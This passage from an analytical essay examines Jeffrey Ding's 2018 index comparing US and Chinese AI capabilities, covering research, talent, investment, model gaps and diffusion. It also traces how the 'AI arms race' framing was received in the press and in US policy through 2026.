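Research has changed most. In 2021 the United States had 64 of the 100 most-cited AI papers and China had 33, but three years later China trailed by only 5. China also publishes more than twice as many AI papers as the United States, although nearly 40 percent of papers in the database have no known country. But American AI patents received 52 percent of citations by later patents between 2010 and 2024, compared with 30 percent for Chinese ones. The count of notable models is less certain, because Stanford HAI's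 online summary of the chapter gives 59 and 35, but the ratio is nearly the same.

Talent is harder to compare because the AI Index's data on authors and inventors leaves out China. The United States has 220,520 of them, more than four times as many as any other country in the data. But the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and foreign researchers were a large part of the American advantage that Ding described in 2019.

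The gap is widest in private investment, where the American total is 23 times China's. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) says this figure understates Chinese spending, because government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Even if all of that had come in a single decade, it would add only about $18 billion a year, bringing China's annual total to around $31 billion, roughly a ninth of the American one.

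Nobody has a good replacement for the phone count. The evidence is mixed on Ding's suggestion that future algorithms might need less data. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic (AI-generated) data can fully replace real data in the first stage of training. But careful data selection helped OLMo 3.1 Think 32B match Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If selection matters this much, counting the people who produce data is a poor way to estimate the data's value.

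The ratios in the table range from 0.04 to 1.63. Their average could well be near 0.5 again, but it would not describe any of the individual ratios.

### How can Chinese models be so close?

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in money or chips. In March 2026, according to Quartz, Anthropic's best model led its closest Chinese competitor by 2.7 percentage points. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best public closed models, while the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. This reverses part of the picture in Ding's testimony, which gave American dominance of open-source software as a main reason for his conclusion.

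A three-month lag is much shorter than the difference in computing power would suggest. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. If American capacity grew at that rate, a country with a fifth as much would have the capacity the United States had about 16 months earlier. Chinese developers must be making up the difference in some other way.

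Part of the explanation is that training a leading model takes only a fraction of a country's chips. Companies use the rest to run experiments and serve customers, so a Chinese laboratory can concentrate its chips on one large training run. Training DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, caused an estimated 597 tonnes of carbon emissions, compared with 8,930 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Emissions also depend on the source of electricity, but a fifteenfold difference suggests that DeepSeek used much less computing power.

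Reproducing an advance also takes less work than making one. The Center for Data Innovation observed in 2019 that Chinese researchers could quickly reproduce new algorithms because their inventors published how they worked. A laboratory that knows an approach will succeed can skip the failed experiments that went into finding it. This helps a follower stay close to the leader but not overtake it.

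The short lag has limits as a measure, too. It covers only released models, so it misses any lead companies have in unreleased ones. It also varies by task: Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a cybersecurity gap roughly twice Raschka's. And benchmark scores don't measure how many people a country can serve. Two countries with equally good models but a fivefold difference in chips could differ greatly in how much work AI does for them.

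### Does diffusion matter more than invention?

That last difference is close to what Ding came to see as the main question. He argued that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, matters more to national power than inventing it first. If he is right, the index had a more serious problem than its phone count, because none of its eight measures shows how widely businesses use AI.

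His evidence comes from Britain's relative decline in the late nineteenth century, which is usually explained by Germany and the United States taking the lead in new industries such as electricity, chemicals and steel. In his 2019 talk, Ding disputed this, arguing that these industries spread slowly and probably had little effect on productivity until after 1914. He gave more credit to the "American system" of manufacture, in which machine tools cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. Factories used it to make firearms, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. He thought a Chinese equivalent might be the "industrial internet", which connects factory machines so that a company can, for example, predict when one will need maintenance.

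Ding developed the argument in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He stressed training large numbers of ordinary engineers, who can adapt a general technology to many industries, over relying on a few brilliant inventors. He also cited Japan, which led the United States in important electronics industries in the 1980s but did not overtake it economically. In separate work on what he called China's "diffusion deficit", he argued that China was much weaker at spreading new technologies than at producing them. On this view, counts of Chinese papers and patents overstate the country's strength.

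One reply is that China may spread AI better than it spreads other technologies. The Center for Data Innovation ranked China first in AI adoption in 2019. Li and Yin gave China 7.0 points and the United States 4.1 for "social impact", their measure of how far AI has entered daily life. It was the only dimension in which China led. They pointed to mobile payments, smart cities and industrial robots. China accounted for 51.1 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2023.

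These figures weaken Ding's claim about China but not his claim about diffusion, since they would make China stronger for the reason he gave. They are also indirect evidence. China's manufacturing sector is so large that it would install many robots even if each factory used few, and many robots repeat fixed movements without any AI. Mobile payments are a consumer service, whereas Ding was interested in manufacturing, transport and logistics. A much better test of his argument would compare how much AI raises output per worker in the same industries in both countries.

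## How was the report received, and did it change the debate about an AI race?

Ding's study appeared at a time of American alarm about Chinese AI. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a Washington summit that under China's new AI strategy, the country would catch up with the United States by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. Schmidt wanted a national effort like the one that followed the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Chinese advisers had called AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment", and Americans were now using the phrase for the Chinese strategy that followed.

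Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, agreed with Schmidt. "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind," he said in Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now* (2017). He proposed free education for AI students who would then serve in a reserve corps, while Schmidt asked for more research funding and easier immigration. By the end of the month, CNN had reported Work's views under the headline *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (Cohen, 2017).

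Schmidt's own forecast was milder than his best-known lines suggest. The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that the three dates were his summary of China's goals. The summary was loose, since under the plan China would lead in only some technologies by 2025. When asked for his own view, Schmidt said the two countries would "possibly" be level in five years and that it was hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. Breaking Defense reported that he expected China to catch up and then pass America "extremely quickly", but in the transcript he used those words only about catching up.

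In January 2018, Axios' *Scoop* (2018) published a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official claimed that China was slowly winning the "algorithm battles" in AI. The official used this claim to help justify a single national 5G network, which the government would build and rent to mobile carriers. Axios found it unclear what AI had to do with a mobile network. Scientific American reported that the telecoms regulator, members of Congress and the White House rejected the network plan in less than a day.

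Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, made the fullest argument for a Chinese lead in his book *AI Superpowers*, published six months after Ding's study. Fortune (2018) summarised it as a forecast that China would overtake the United States within a decade. Lee thought that the hard research behind AI was mostly done, so success now depended on turning known algorithms into businesses, and that China had plenty of ambitious entrepreneurs and good-enough engineers to do this. He also thought that once a country had enough computing power and engineering talent, the amount of data would decide whose algorithms were best, and he called China the "Saudi Arabia of data".

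### What the press made of "about half"

Against this background, China's score of 17 to the United States' 33 was news, and it reached a wide audience on 25 April 2018 through Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says*. The score averaged shares of inputs, but the headline presented it as a measure of quality. Having half the engineers, chips and money doesn't make a country's translation software half as accurate. Ding was partly responsible for this reading, because he had used the word "capabilities" himself, and Axios repeated it further down. The article also put the United States ahead on every metric except data, although China also led in start-up funding for 2017.

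Press coverage conveyed the report's main message. Ding told Axios that some of the rhetoric about China's advances was "overblown", and Fortune's *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) presented him as a counterpoint to the belief in an arms race.

People citing the estimate kept dropping its qualifications. In the Future of Life Institute's *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), interviewer Lucas Perry took the index to mean that China was about half as capable on every dimension, although no driver shows a ratio of one half. Ding answered that he had meant the index to replace loose talk about who was "ahead in AI", such as an article that called China the world leader in GANs, a type of image-generating system. In 2020 Wiblin and Harris introduced him with the estimate of "about half" on the same page as the talk in which he rejected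 it.

Other China specialists seem to have published little direct criticism of the study, but that doesn't mean they agreed with it, since few people would bother to refute a figure whose author calls it a rough guess. The most pointed criticism came from Ding. Besides disowning the estimate, he told the Future of Life Institute that he had probably overemphasised government policy, even though one of his aims had been to show that Beijing didn't direct everything. He said he would now look more closely at local governments and at less-covered companies such as iFlytek.

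### Ding's case against the arms race

Ding objected to the term "arms race" even for a race that the United States was winning. He argued that in past arms races each side could count the other's weapons, as Britain and France did with ironclad warships in the nineteenth century and the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles. Armies adopt AI across intelligence, logistics and communications, so there is no equivalent total to count. Ding told Wiblin and Harris that he expected competition over particular military uses, but not on the scale of the Cold War.

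This argument is weaker than it was in 2019, because advanced AI now depends on large numbers of specialised chips, which researchers do count. But unlike a missile, the same chip can run software for a hospital or an air force, so researchers can use chip counts to estimate how much AI a country could run but can learn little from them about what its military can do with it.

Ding also thought that describing AI research as a contest between two national teams left out most of how it works. Microsoft had one of its largest laboratories in Beijing. Ding followed the careers of Chinese doctoral students who had held its fellowships and found that many moved to the United States, some of them to other American companies, while others stayed at the laboratory. When the investor Peter Thiel attacked Google for working in China, Ding replied that Google was there to find talent that the American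 immigration system kept out.

Another argument was about how countries should judge cooperation. Suppose that a joint project would benefit China by 10 points and Germany by 8. If these were the only two countries, and Germany cared only about its relative position, it should refuse, because it would end up 2 points behind. But if Britain would take Germany's place on the same terms, refusing leaves Germany 10 points behind China and 8 behind Britain. Ding thought that American policymakers reasoned as if there were only two players, and he admitted that his own conversation with Perry had the same bias. The argument depends on a substitute being available, so it works well for ordinary research projects but badly for the most advanced chips, which very few companies can make.

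Ding warned that a belief in Chinese superiority could influence policy even if it was false. Officials could use China as a "bogeyman" to justify what they already wanted, and he gave the 5G memo as his example. The memo illustrates that motive well, but not the effect on policy, since its plan failed at once. Ding also noted that while Americans worried about China's 2017 plan, Chinese strategists thought their own country was behind, because the Obama White House had issued three papers on AI in 2016 and Japan had plans for robotics.

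### "Beyond the AI Arms Race"

In November 2018, Ding made his argument in *Foreign Affairs*, in a review of Lee's book written with Zwetsloot and Toner. In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, they noted that "AI arms race" had produced fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and now produced more than 50,000. They went through Lee's reasons one at a time and never mentioned the index, which made for a better argument than a score.

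They disputed Lee's belief that the age of discovery was over. They argued that deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, was still advancing, as it had before, through many small and medium-sized innovations. Basic research laboratories, where Lee conceded an American lead, would therefore keep producing things that entrepreneurs couldn't.

They accepted that China had more data but doubted how useful it would be. Records of what Chinese consumers read help a company predict what they will read next, but are of little use to a military. Even Tencent, according to insiders, struggled to combine the data held by its own departments. They were similarly sceptical of government money. Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania had cited China's $150 billion semiconductor fund as evidence of its edge, but the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung spent nearly $27 billion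 on its chip business in 2017.

Zwetsloot and colleagues were fair to Lee, who had warned against an arms race and thought that America led in self-driving cars. They argued that exaggerating China's strengths would encourage the zero-sum thinking he wanted to avoid, and might lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early. They were less careful with Schmidt, and quoted his summary of China's goals as his own prediction.

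Later events supported their view of research, at least at first. In a June 2023 interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding said that Chinese laboratories had needed about one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He and a co-author had reviewed 26 Chinese large language models and found nothing like InstructGPT, the method of training on human feedback that led to ChatGPT. Lee's forecast looks better now that the best Chinese models are only months behind, but there is little sign that a larger supply of consumer data is the reason.

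### The case that there is a race

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, disagreed with Ding about both the danger from China and the word "race". He wrote *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* in The National Interest to "sound an alarm" that China could overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade. He developed the essay with Schmidt, and the version from Harvard's Belfer Center describes AI as an existential priority for the Chinese Communist Party. They acknowledged the dangers of an unconstrained arms race, but concluded that the United States "can and must win" this one.

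Ding's index can't refute this, because it measured inputs at a single point in time, while Allison was writing about the use of AI and where China would be in ten years. A country can have half of another's inputs and still be gaining quickly. Allison's emphasis on application is also close to Ding's later view that adoption matters more than invention, though they disagreed about whether China was good at adopting AI.

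The alarmed forecasts were too early but not absurd. Schmidt's five-year forecast ran out in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese laboratories were still behind. Four years later they are much closer. It would have been badly wrong to conclude from Ding's estimate of "about half" that China could be ignored, though he never recommended that.

A different argument for racing doesn't depend on China's current strength, so evidence that China is behind doesn't rebut it. If the first country to build very advanced AI gains a lasting advantage, even a small lead is very valuable and a distant rival is still a threat. This idea became influential in the Biden administration, according to Transformer's 2026 history of the subject, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

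### Did the score itself encourage the idea of a race?

"Deciphering China's AI Dream" probably changed the debate a little. Ding wanted to correct the claim that China was winning, but he gave China and the United States one score each and scored no other country, which still presented AI as a contest between the two. Readers who wanted to hold China back could also have used the index, since it placed America's largest lead in hardware.

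The opposing argument is that the idea of an AI race was already popular without Ding's index. Schmidt and Work had spoken, and the 5G memo had been written, before the study came out. In a Democratic presidential debate in late 2019, Andrew Yang said that America was potentially losing "the AI arms race to China", and Pascal and Hwang (2019) used his remark to argue for a mixture of competition and cooperation. Yang wouldn't have said this if he had believed Ding's score. The index therefore seems to have countered the belief that China was ahead, while leaving the idea of a contest unchanged or slightly stronger.

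Recent American officials have treated the United States' lead over China in AI as another reason to race. In clips played on a Brookings podcast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially" and that the United States wants to keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

### Evidence of influence

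There is good evidence that people in and around government read Ding. A congressional commission invited him to testify in 2019 and heard him again a few years later. At the later hearing, he said that about 400 universities in the United States had at least one researcher with a paper at a top AI conference, compared with 100 in China. Newspapers including the *Washington Post* also cited his work.

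Gregory Allen had been among the alarmed, and had called Schmidt's 2017 speech a "wake-up call". In a 2019 report on China's AI strategy, he thanked Ding and other translators of Chinese texts. He drew on Ding's translations rather than his index, and the translations may well have mattered more, since other analysts could use them whatever they thought about an AI race.

None of this shows that the study changed any official's decision, since a commission can hear a witness and then ignore him. The alarm also continued. Eight months after Ding published, Ignatius (2018) reported in *China's application of AI should be a Sputnik moment for the U.S* that corporate and government leaders agreed the country needed a Sputnik moment.

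American policy then moved towards Schmidt's position. He chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022, and the Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer traces these changes to Schmidt's commission, technology companies and several research centres, and doesn't mention Ding. A single history can miss people, but it would probably have included Ding if he had changed the course of American policy.

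### The race in 2025 and 2026

Ding has since changed how he talks about an AI race. In 2019 he wanted to dispel the idea of an arms race, but in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) he argued that the United States was training for the wrong race. He said national security circles imagined a sprint that one country would win within a few years by reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. Ding instead proposed a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. He told the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026) that the test was whether breakthroughs reached small businesses in places like Qinghai, an inland Chinese province, or Iowa, where he grew up.

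This message is more practical for officials who will compete with China whatever he says, but it partly accepts the idea of a race. Although a marathon with no finish line is hardly a race, readers may remember the competition and forget the qualification, as they did with "about half".

Ding's disagreement with the sprinters is largely about time. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he disputed Anthropic's premises and argued that armies and economies would need years to reorganise around AI. If AI changes national power only after ten years or more, export controls look less attractive, because they may push China to build its own advanced chip industry in the meantime. If the change comes by 2028, delaying China by a year or two could be decisive. Neither side can settle the question of timing by comparing the two countries' present capabilities.

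American policymakers still talk about an AI race. The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race", and the House Foreign Affairs Committee heard testimony from FDD in January 2026 titled *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*. The plan does identify slow adoption as a bottleneck, which is Ding's concern, but he told the South China Morning Post that the administration was treating an ankle sprain while the patient bled out. Ding uses "diffusion" to mean the use of AI by ordinary firms at home, but administration officials use the word differently. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology, which is an export goal.

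Opposition to the term has grown too. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described a contest with no clear prize or finish line, and Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026) denied that it was a race. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), says the story of a race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". China's policy partly supports his view. Its AI+ Initiative, a national programme for spreading AI through industry, does not mention AGI, according to Transformer, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power as a state-led attempt would require. Several Chinese companies do say they are pursuing AGI, though with far less money than their American rivals.

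The same paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted, as Ding worried in 2019. There are small signs of this. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. By May 2026, however, the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the US side.
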